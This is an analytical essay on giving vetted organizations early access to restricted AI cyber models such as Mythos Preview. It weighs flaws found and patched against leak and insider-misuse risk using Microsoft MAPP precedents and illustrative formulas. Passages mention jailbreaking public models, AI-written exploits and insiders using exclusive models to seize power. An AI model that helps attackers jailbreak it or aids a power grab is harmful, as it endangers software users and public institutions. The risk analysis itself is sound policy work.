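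Access helps defenders more than attackers only if the recipient can fix the flaws it finds and the fixes reach users before an attacker finds the same flaws. Someone must also have been likely to exploit those flaws, or fixing them prevents no attacks. And the recipient has to keep attackers from getting the model or the list of flaws it hasn't yet fixed.

### What the partners found

The best evidence on these conditions comes from Project Glasswing. In its first report, on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. That suggests a large effect, though Mozilla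 may also have searched harder the second time.

By October the numbers were much larger. Help Net Security reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. According to CNA, Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures came from a survey of a limited number of partners. That number was 33, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Glasswing had about 200 partners, roughly six times as many, so Anthropic's estimate is close to what you get by scaling up the survey results. The estimate is too high if the partners that answered were those that had found the most flaws.

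A count of flaws is also a poor measure of prevented misuse, since attackers would never have found or bothered with many of them. Anthropic gives one direct example of a prevented crime, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a $1.5 million transfer. Someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to push the transfer through. A public model might have done as well, because spotting fraud does not require writing exploits.

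Some outside evidence suggests that defenders are finding more flaws. Epoch AI found a spike in vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and believes that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase. But this evidence covers all AI tools, not just restricted ones, and does not show whether attacks have become rarer.

### The open-source scan

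Separately from its partners' work, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This assumes that the checked flaws were typical, but the firms may have started with the most convincing ones.

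These results show a benefit of having the model but are little evidence for sharing it. Anthropic could have scanned open-source code without giving any bank or security firm access, because the outside firms needed only the findings. The case for giving access depends more on companies' private code, which their own engineers know and can repair.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how many flaws maintainers had received and patched by May, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals in November:

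| Open-source scan | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Share of those confirmed as real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. That still left 4,458 unfixed, as far as Anthropic knew.

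The rate of confirmed flaws overstates the benefit of giving defenders access. It includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A maintainer may decline to fix a flaw because, for example, the affected code is hard to reach in practice, in which case a fix would do little to reduce misuse.

Maintainers also considered the flaws less serious than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If the maintainers are right, a count based on Claude's ratings overstates the number of serious flaws by almost 80%.

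### Disputes over the figures

The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected early on that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for all this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no test results to support this.

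Anthropic has since published more details of the open-source flaws, so outsiders can check some of them. The partners' 129,000 flaws are harder to check because most are in private code and Anthropic has published only totals.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has done the most thorough outside count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, up 15 since September. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws in November, up 208 since September. Either the two records measure different things or one of them is out of date, and Anthropic has not fully explained the difference.

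Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the programme look worse than it was, because maintainers can't be expected to fix a flaw before they hear about it. The share of the 5,087 reported flaws that were fixed is still low, at about 4% using the 217 figure and 12% on Anthropic's count.

VulnCheck also notes that curl's maintainers received 34 reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other 9. VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on the 94.2% rate, but that rate applies to findings that security firms had reviewed, while OSS Scanner sends its findings without human review. The curl case does show that skipping this review leaves the work to maintainers, who then have less time to fix real flaws.

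### Why patching is slow

Most open-source maintainers are volunteers or work for small foundations. In May some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but it presumably calculated this from flaws that maintainers had already patched, so the average would not yet have included the slowest cases. By November Anthropic was still holding reports of serious flaws that were more than 90 days old and past their disclosure deadline, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

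Companies can patch their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed to these companies not having to coordinate with volunteers. Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, so customers did not need a restricted model to get this benefit.

However, defenders who own the code do not always fix the flaws found in it. Punto Informatico reported in October that defenders had released over 9,300 patches for more than 135,000 flaws found by the partners and Anthropic's scan, or about 7 patches per 100 flaws. The share of flaws repaired may be higher, because one patch can fix several. Many of the flaws are minor, but more than 33,000 were serious. Even if every patch had fixed a serious flaw, most of the serious flaws would still have been open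 unless many patches fixed more than one.

Restricted models can help with the repairs too. In June Anthropic wrote that many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new software before releasing it. Checking before release may be the more valuable use, because a flaw caught then never reaches customers, so nobody has to persuade them to install an update.

In August Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that secure open-source software, partly by automating patching. Credits pay for the model but not for the hours a volunteer spends deciding whether a patch will break something else, so they will help less where human review takes most of the time.

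### An unpatched flaw as a liability

When a defender finds a flaw, misuse becomes slightly more likely at first, because an attacker can steal a description of the flaw from somebody's files instead of searching for it. The discovery reduces misuse only once users install the fix.

Suppose a programme finds 1,000 serious flaws and its partners fix 300 of them in time. Without the programme, attackers would have found and used 2% of the flaws, so the 300 repairs prevent 6 attacks. Now suppose somebody steals the list of the other 700 and uses 10% of them, which makes 70 attacks. Of these, 14 would have happened anyway, so the leak adds 56. The programme prevents more attacks than it causes, on average, only if the chance of such a leak is below about 11%.

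If the partners fix 600 flaws instead, they prevent 12 attacks and a leak adds only 32. The programme then prevents more attacks than it causes, on average, unless the chance of a leak is above about 37%. Doubling the number of repairs more than triples this break-even chance. The numbers are invented and leave out misuse of the model itself, but they show why faster patching matters so much, since it both prevents more attacks and shortens the list of flaws that a thief could steal.

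The 2% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly recorded vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two, or about 0.5%. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very useful to attackers. The low rate may also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which would be a success. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the flaws with similar ones that nobody had reported.

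The actual number of unrepaired flaws is large. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings in open-source software as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,100 or so were duplicates or flaws that others had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners know of many real flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report. Maintainers can't repair these flaws until they learn of them, and a thief who got into Anthropic's files could use them.

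Anthropic tries to show what it has found without helping attackers. For each finding in the ledger, it first publishes only a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches. This makes the public record safe but doesn't protect the original descriptions, which the security firms and maintainers need in readable form.

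### After the patch

A published patch helps attackers work out the flaw it fixes, which endangers users who have not installed it. Security specialists call a publicly known flaw like this an N-day. In June, Anthropic introduced a study of N-days by noting that they cause a large share of the real harm in cybersecurity.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, for example to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed the library, but makers of routers and other devices still have to add the new version to their products, and owners have to install it. Anthropic's count of patched flaws includes a flaw once the maintainers have fixed it, even if devices still run the old version.

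From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to deal with a serious flaw before publishing it, down from 90, and 45 days for any other flaw. It shortened the deadlines because different models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret no longer protects users for months. Anthropic will agree on longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

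If attackers will soon find a flaw anyway, disclosing it early lets users protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected feature. But if no attacker knew of the flaw and the maintainer misses the deadline, Anthropic will have revealed it to attackers before a patch is ready. At 2026 patching rates, this could happen often. The shorter deadline will reduce misuse only if it makes maintainers work faster or if Anthropic sends them more patches that need little checking.

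A head start probably helps defenders less in biology, where a new vaccine or drug takes far longer to develop than a software patch. Approved scientists might still use a restricted model to design treatments or detect outbreaks earlier. Those benefits could be large, but most would arrive too late to prevent misuse during a window of a few months.

### Could defenders have used public models?

Defenders would have gained little from the restricted model if public models could have found the same flaws. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* describes an academic paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the bugs credited to Mythos. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck says that in another case, the startup AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL,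 a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

If its testers knew where to look, the academic paper has the same weakness as AISLE's earlier tests of small models. The OpenSSL case is stronger evidence because AISLE wasn't told where to look. But a few overlapping finds do not show that other tools would have found most of the 129,000.

The objection also weakens the concern about misuse, because if a public model can find a flaw, an attacker can find it without an approved account. In that case, restricted access adds little benefit and little risk for searching source code. The case for giving defenders Mythos to search with was strongest in the spring, when public models were still clearly behind.

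The restricted models' lasting advantage is in writing exploits, which helps attackers more directly than defenders. Defenders use exploits to confirm that flaws are real and decide which of several hundred to fix first. This can speed up repairs, because checking flaws is one of the things that slows them down. But a defender still has to write, test and distribute a patch, while an attacker with a working exploit can start breaking in. Giving people this ability therefore reduces misuse only if honest users greatly outnumber dishonest ones and use it to repair flaws faster. Among approved security teams, honest users probably outnumber dishonest ones by more than enough, but the patching figures leave more doubt about whether repairs would speed up.

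### Organizations without access

Even a successful programme may move some attacks instead of preventing them. A ransomware gang that finds a large bank too hard to break into can try a small one. If half the gangs that fail against Glasswing's partners succeed elsewhere, the programme prevents only half as many attacks as the partners would count from their own records. A spy who wants one company's secrets is less likely to switch targets, so repairs at that company are more likely to prevent the attack.

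Software makers' fixes also protect their customers, which is a good reason to favour them over companies that only protect themselves. When Microsoft fixes Windows, small banks and hospitals get the fix too, but a large bank that fixes its private payment system makes nobody else safer, and the gangs that used to target it may look for easier victims. Anthropic chose many partners whose software others rely on.

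Smaller organizations can still be worse off for a while. They often install updates late, so attackers can learn from every patch a large software maker releases about a flaw that the small organization has not yet closed. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. A big bank can test and install them quickly, but a small hospital with two technicians may fall further behind. Automatic updates or a service that installs them would help the hospital more than cheaper scanning, which does not solve the problem of installing fixes for software that somebody else wrote.

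### What if only insiders have the model?

When a developer withholds a model from outsiders, its own staff still have access, and perhaps a few officials do too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. On this view, refusing all outside access lowers the risk from dishonest customers but raises the risk from the developer's own leadership, or from a government that takes control of the model.

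Suppose a developer's executives secretly wanted to use an unreleased model to break into a rival's network or a ministry's email. If the targets had never used the model, they could not have searched their own systems with it and might not recognize the attack. After months of access, they would have repaired some of the flaws it can find and would know roughly what it can do. Access therefore reduces the executives' advantage even if the recipients never suspect them.

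The effect on misuse depends on who the recipients are. One group would find it hard to control fifty companies and agencies with different owners in several countries, but giving the model to a single security agency and refusing everyone else adds another powerful insider. In the summer of 2026, US officials were deciding which customers could use some new models. One government could therefore shape the whole list, which made the number of recipients less reassuring than it seemed.

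However, wider access restrains insiders only if some recipients can check on the developer. A bank with an API account can test its own software, but it can't see what the developer's executives are doing with the same model. The executives may be using a newer version that no customer has heard of, and they can cut the bank off within minutes. To check on the developer, an auditor would need to know which models exist, who can use them without safeguards, and whether the logs of internal use are complete. It would also need a way to raise the alarm that the developer can't block.

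Few customers will have such powers, and most do not need them. A few independent auditors with access to the internal logs would probably prevent more misuse by insiders than a thousand more companies with API accounts. Those companies may still be worth approving for the flaws they will fix, but that is a separate benefit that depends on how fast they fix them.

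## How large is the added risk in numbers?

Nobody has published enough data to count the misuse that vetted access adds, so any figure is a rough estimate. Assuming 200 approved organizations and moderate guesses about the people in them, the estimate is about 0.024 serious cases per window, or one case in roughly 40 windows. More pessimistic guesses give more than one case per window. The biggest unknown is how often approved users turn to crime, and the best evidence on that comes from older programmes and court cases that did not involve AI.

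### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

The closest precedent is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft tells security firms about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes. Adegbite (2008) announced its launch in *October 2008 Monthly Bulletin Release*. Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team managed the programme, explained that attackers had been taking apart Microsoft's monthly updates to learn which flaws they fixed. Antivirus makers had to do the same before they could block the attacks, and MAPP gives them a head start over the attackers.

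MAPP members get a technical description of each flaw, instructions for detecting an attack, and a harmless file that triggers the flaw, all of which would also be useful to an attacker. Microsoft therefore vets the firms, makes them sign non-disclosure agreements and sends the details only shortly before the update. As in the AI programmes, vetted companies get something dangerous early because they can use it to protect others. MAPP has also run long enough to have had failures.

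In March 2012, two days after Microsoft released a fix for a security flaw, somebody published code that used the flaw to crash unpatched systems. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match what MAPP members had received. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) reported that a Chinese member company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had leaked confidential MAPP data and that Microsoft had expelled it.

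The other two leaks are only suspected. In 2021 attackers broke into the email systems of thousands of organizations that used Microsoft Exchange. TechCentral's *Microsoft may revamp bug disclosures after suspected leak* (2021) reported that Microsoft was reconsidering what it shared with at least some of MAPP's 81 members. Microsoft had looked into at least two Chinese companies, according to Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak*. Gizmodo reported that Microsoft saw "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, but Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed that a member was responsible.

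In 2025 attackers targeted SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. According to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. It released patches the next day. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reported that Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro blamed a MAPP leak. The timing is suspicious, but somebody had discovered the original flaw in May, so the details could have leaked another way. The Chinese government denied any involvement.

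### From three leaks to a rate

MAPP had 47 members in July 2009, according to Microsoft (2009), and 81 in 2021. If it averaged 70 members over the 17 years to the end of 2025, that makes about 1,200 member-years. The one confirmed leak gives a rate of 0.08% per member per year, and including the two unconfirmed leaks raises it to 0.25%. Because three events are so few, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05% to 0.7% if all three leaks were real.

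The confirmed rate is best read as a lower bound, because a member that passed details to a spy agency would probably never be caught. It is also an average across all members. Gizmodo reported that only some of them received the attack code for Exchange in 2021, so the leak rate among firms that held the most dangerous material may have been higher.

An approved AI customer could be more likely to leak than a MAPP member. It has access for months instead of days, and many of its employees may use the model. Microsoft also bars firms that sell penetration-testing tools from MAPP, while the AI programmes have a special tier for penetration testers. But a MAPP member can leak by forwarding one file, while someone who shares a login to an AI model leaves records on the developer's servers. A leak rate of 0.5% a year seems a reasonable guess for an AI programme. At that rate, MAPP would have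 had six leaks by the end of 2025, twice the number of suspected leaks.

Microsoft responded to the 2025 case by cutting back access in July for firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These firms now get general information six hours before the update and no attack code. Microsoft's partner list still included Alibaba and Baidu in mid-2026. Other partners also get less notice than before. Childs said the first details used to go out two weeks ahead, but experienced partners now get them five days ahead and most newer ones 24 hours ahead. Shorter notice makes a leak less useful to attackers because they have less time to exploit it before the patch arrives. AI developers can't easily copy this, because a bank needs more than a day to search its software for flaws with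 a new model.

### Trusted insiders who turned to crime

MAPP gives a leak rate for organizations, but an estimate also needs a rate of misuse by individuals, and for that there are only individual cases. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, stole at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to give up $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and a house, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

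Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin worked for companies that help ransomware victims, Goldberg as an incident responder at Sygnia and Martin as a negotiator at DigitalMint. Between April and December 2023, they and Angelo Martino carried out their own ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* said they had extorted millions. Martino, another ransomware negotiator, also went to prison, and the authorities seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

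All four had jobs that would probably have helped them qualify for a cyber access programme, but their cases show only that people in such jobs sometimes commit crimes. To get a rate, we would also need to know how many people in similar jobs stayed honest and how many committed crimes without being caught. If 300,000 people had jobs like Goldberg's in 2023, three offenders would be 1 in 100,000. But the 300,000 figure is a guess, and we are looking at 2023 only because these three were caught.

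The ransomware cases also show why not every crime by an approved user should be counted as added risk. Goldberg and his partners used ransomware that other criminals had developed and didn't need a restricted AI model, so having Mythos on their work computers might have made no difference. All these cases concern hacking, so they are weak evidence about biologists.

### The formula

A simple estimate counts misuse by approved users, adds misuse by outsiders who get in through a leak, and then removes what would have happened anyway:

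added misuse = (approved users × misuse rate + organizations × leak rate × share of leaks reaching malicious users) × window × share of misuse that released models would not have allowed

The part in brackets is the number of cases per year, where a "case" is a serious crime, such as a break-in at another company. Multiplying it by the window, in years, gives the number of cases before the public can get the same capability. The last share removes the cases in which the criminal could have done the same with a public or open-weight model.

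All the inputs below are illustrative:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approved organizations | 200 | Roughly the size of Project Glasswing in June 2026 |
| Approved users | 10,000 | 50 per organization |
| Misuse rate | 1 in 100,000 users a year | Guess |
| Leak rate | 0.5% of organizations a year | Twice MAPP's rate of suspected leaks |
| Share of leaks reaching malicious users | 10% | Guess |
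| Window | 0.4 years | About five months, within AISI's range for the open-weight lag |
| Share that released models would not have allowed | 30% | Guess |

With 10,000 users and a misuse rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, approved users cause 0.1 cases a year. The 200 organizations have a total of one leak a year, and a tenth of leaks reach somebody malicious, which adds another 0.1 cases. That makes 0.2 cases a year, or 0.08 in a 0.4-year window. Released models would have allowed 70% of these anyway, so the programme adds 0.024 cases. With 50 organizations and 2,500 users, it adds 0.006 cases.

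If a new window opens as soon as the last one closes, as has happened so far with each new version of Mythos, 0.024 cases per window works out to 0.06 per year, or about one case every 17 years. The chance of at least one case in five years is then about one in four. These figures don't subtract any attacks that defenders prevent by using the same models.

Limiting each organization to 25 users instead of 50 would lower the estimate by only a quarter, from 0.024 to 0.018. Misuse by users would halve, but the formula keeps each organization's leak rate the same. Fewer logins should also mean fewer leaks, so the true reduction is probably somewhat larger.

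The result also grows in proportion to the size of the programme. At the same rates and with 50 users each, the 2,000 organizations and workspaces in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would add 0.24 cases per window if all of them had the most dangerous model. Most of them probably have the milder tier, which allows little that the public model does not, so the last share in the formula should be close to zero for them. An estimate for a programme with tiers should therefore be the sum of separate estimates for each tier.

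### Compared with the developer's own staff

Suppose the developer has 3,000 employees who can use the model and who misuse it at the same rate as the outsiders. They would cause 0.03 cases a year. The developer can also leak, like any other organization, which adds 0.0005 cases a year. Over the same window, and with the same 30% share, the total is about 0.004 cases.

Approving 200 organizations would then raise the total risk from about 0.004 to 0.028, or about 7.6-fold. The absolute figure is the better basis for a decision, because a large multiple of a tiny risk may still be tiny. The multiple is mainly useful for checking the claim that outsiders add no risk because staff already have access.

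Employees may also be riskier than this comparison suggests, because they get access to the model before any customer does. The developer monitors them more closely, but nobody outside the company knows how well that monitoring works.

The leak of Mythos Preview in April 2026 suggests that one leak per window is possible. If one leak per window were certain, leaks would contribute 1 × 10% × 30%, or 0.03 cases. Misuse by approved users adds 0.012, for a total of 0.042, nearly twice the first estimate. The added risk would still be small, because most leaks are assumed to reach people who do no serious harm, as the Discord group's source claimed about its members.

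But the group got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so a leak like that should be counted in the baseline, along with leaks by the developer's staff. The baseline then rises from 0.004 to 0.034 cases, and adding the 200 organizations at the ordinary leak rate brings the total to 0.058. Outsiders now raise the risk only 1.7-fold, although they add as many cases as before. Anyone who quotes such a multiple should therefore say whether they counted contractors as staff or as outsiders.

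### Which guesses matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each guess matters:

| Input changed | Low value | Cases per window | High value | Cases per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse rate per user per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Leak rate per organization per year | 0.08% | 0.014 | 5% | 0.13 |
| Share of leaks reaching malicious users | 1% | 0.013 | 100% | 0.13 |
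| Window | 0.2 years | 0.012 | 1 year | 0.06 |
| Share that released models would not have allowed | 5% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.08 |

The misuse rate matters most by far, because we know so little about it. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too high for serious crimes by security professionals, but no published data from an AI programme rules it out. Developers could narrow the range by publishing how many approved users they have caught misusing their access. Even finding no cases among 10,000 users after a year would be informative, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about ten known cases if monitoring caught them all.

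Dishonest employees and leaks each contribute half of the estimate, so better vetting alone or better login security alone can lower it by at most half. Shortening the window or lowering the last share reduces the risk from both routes.

The last share depends on who the misuser is. In the earlier invented example, a thief who could jailbreak a public model gained 10 of the restricted model's 40 exploits (25%), and a thief who relied on an open-weight model gained 25 exploits (63%). An average of 30% therefore assumes that most misusers know how to jailbreak. If most are ordinary thieves with a stolen password, 60% would be a better guess, and the estimate would double to 0.048.

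### When organizations share a supplier

The formula adds up leak rates as if each organization failed independently. But organizations share contractors, cloud services and open-source tools, so one break-in can expose many of them at once.

The formula gives the same answer for two extreme cases because both average one leak a year. In the first, 200 organizations each have an independent 0.5% annual chance of a leak, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. In the second, all 200 depend on one supplier, which has a 0.5% annual chance of a breach that exposes everybody. On average, nothing happens in 199 years out of 200, and all 200 organizations leak at once in the remaining year.

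For access to the model, the shared supplier is in one respect the better arrangement, because a thief needs only one login and another 199 don't make the model more capable. But he could spread his requests across 200 accounts so that none looks unusual, and the developer would have to suspend 200 honest customers to stop him. If the supplier also stores the unpatched flaws the model has found, the shared arrangement is clearly worse, because the thief gets lists from 200 companies instead of one.

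An organization that brings in its own little-known contractors adds a new way for access to leak. One that uses a supplier already serving fifty other members barely raises the chance of a leak, but it increases the damage if that supplier fails. A developer can get a better estimate by asking applicants which suppliers can reach the model and counting each supplier only once.

### Why a rare case can matter most

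A count of cases gives a stolen customer list the same weight as a national power cut. To compare harms, we have to multiply the number of cases by the average damage per case, and a few extreme cases can dominate that average.

Williams admitted that his thefts cost his employer about $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). That figure excludes damage to anyone attacked with the tools, but it can serve as an illustration. If every case of misuse cost $35 million, the expected 0.024 cases per window would cost $840,000. If one case in a hundred instead cost $10 billion, the average cost per case would rise to about $135 million and the expected cost per window to $3.2 million. Those rare cases would account for about three-quarters of the expected cost.

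Past cases would probably not reveal this. Someone who looked at ten of them would have a 90% chance of finding no disaster, and in that case would conclude that the average harm was $35 million. A programme can therefore have a good record for years even though most of its expected harm comes from a disaster that has not happened yet.

This matters most for biology. If 500 approved life scientists had the same misuse rate as the security workers, the formula would give 0.0006 cases per window from their own misuse. That would be reassuring for ordinary crimes, but one engineered pathogen could do more harm than all the hacking cases combined. The formula also leaves out theft of the weights and copying the model by training another on its answers. Both should be rarer than misused logins but would give the model's abilities to many more people.

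### A model of how much safeguards deter

Researchers have built more detailed models of AI misuse, though not for vetted access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from a public AI assistant below a set level. The paper, by researchers from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, mainly covers "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

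Their formula for the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that somebody succeeds after working for a time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

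In this risk model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. To estimate the delay, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. A novice who needs 200 answers and can use ten a day would need 20 days with an unrestricted AI model, or 60 if getting past the safeguards took another 40. Perhaps half of all would-be attackers would work for 20 days, but only a tenth would work for 60. The safeguards would then stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have got all the answers they needed.

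Vetted access fits easily into this model. If the developer switches off the safeguards for a dishonest user, he doesn't lose those 40 days, so access puts him back at 20. But the comparison should be with the assistants already on sale, not with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts, which should be allowed to rise because a leak can bring in criminals who would not have tried before. The 30% share in the simpler formula is a crude substitute for comparing the two success curves.

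Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden publication of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that reacted within one month would be in time. This result depends on their defining an attempt as more than two weeks of effort. It offers little reassurance about hacking, where engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, perhaps including the assumption that attempts are independent.

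### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

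They calculated an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the previous one had worked. For an attack with five steps, raising the chance at each step from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance of success from 33% to 59%. This is one reason a restricted model that is only slightly better at each task might be much better at whole attacks.

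The researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor in one scenario, in which a moderately skilled gang attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. Each expert gave about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

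The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think these decreases are partly an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower ranges than the very lopsided baseline ranges, which lowers the average. Where damage rose, AI mostly brought in more attackers in some scenarios, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging. Counting cases would leave out part of the added risk, because access could also make each case worse.

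These results compare attackers who have unrestricted use of the best model with attackers who hardly use AI at all, so they don't measure the marginal risk of vetted access. To estimate that risk, the researchers could run the calculation once with the abilities of released models and once with those of the restricted model, counting only attackers who could plausibly get an approved login. Their existing method allows this because it links each factor to scores on hacking tests. They would need harder tests, though, since the best model they considered completed 55% of the tasks on one of them and Mythos came later.

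Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. That caution is warranted because, in the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The experts and Claude agreed fairly well on the chance that a step succeeds but not on the number of attackers or the damage. The simple formula has the same problem because its most important input is also an estimate of how many people turn to crime.

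The estimate of 0.024 may be too low because experts tend to report the most likely value of an uncertain quantity, and the average can be far higher if there is a small chance of a very large value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is the lowest value, plus four times the most likely value, plus the highest value, all divided by six. If the misuse rate is most likely 1 in 100,000 but could be as low as 1 in a million or as high as 1 in 1,000, its average is about 17 in 100,000. Using that average and leaving the other inputs unchanged, 200 organizations add 0.22 cases per window, about nine times the original estimate.
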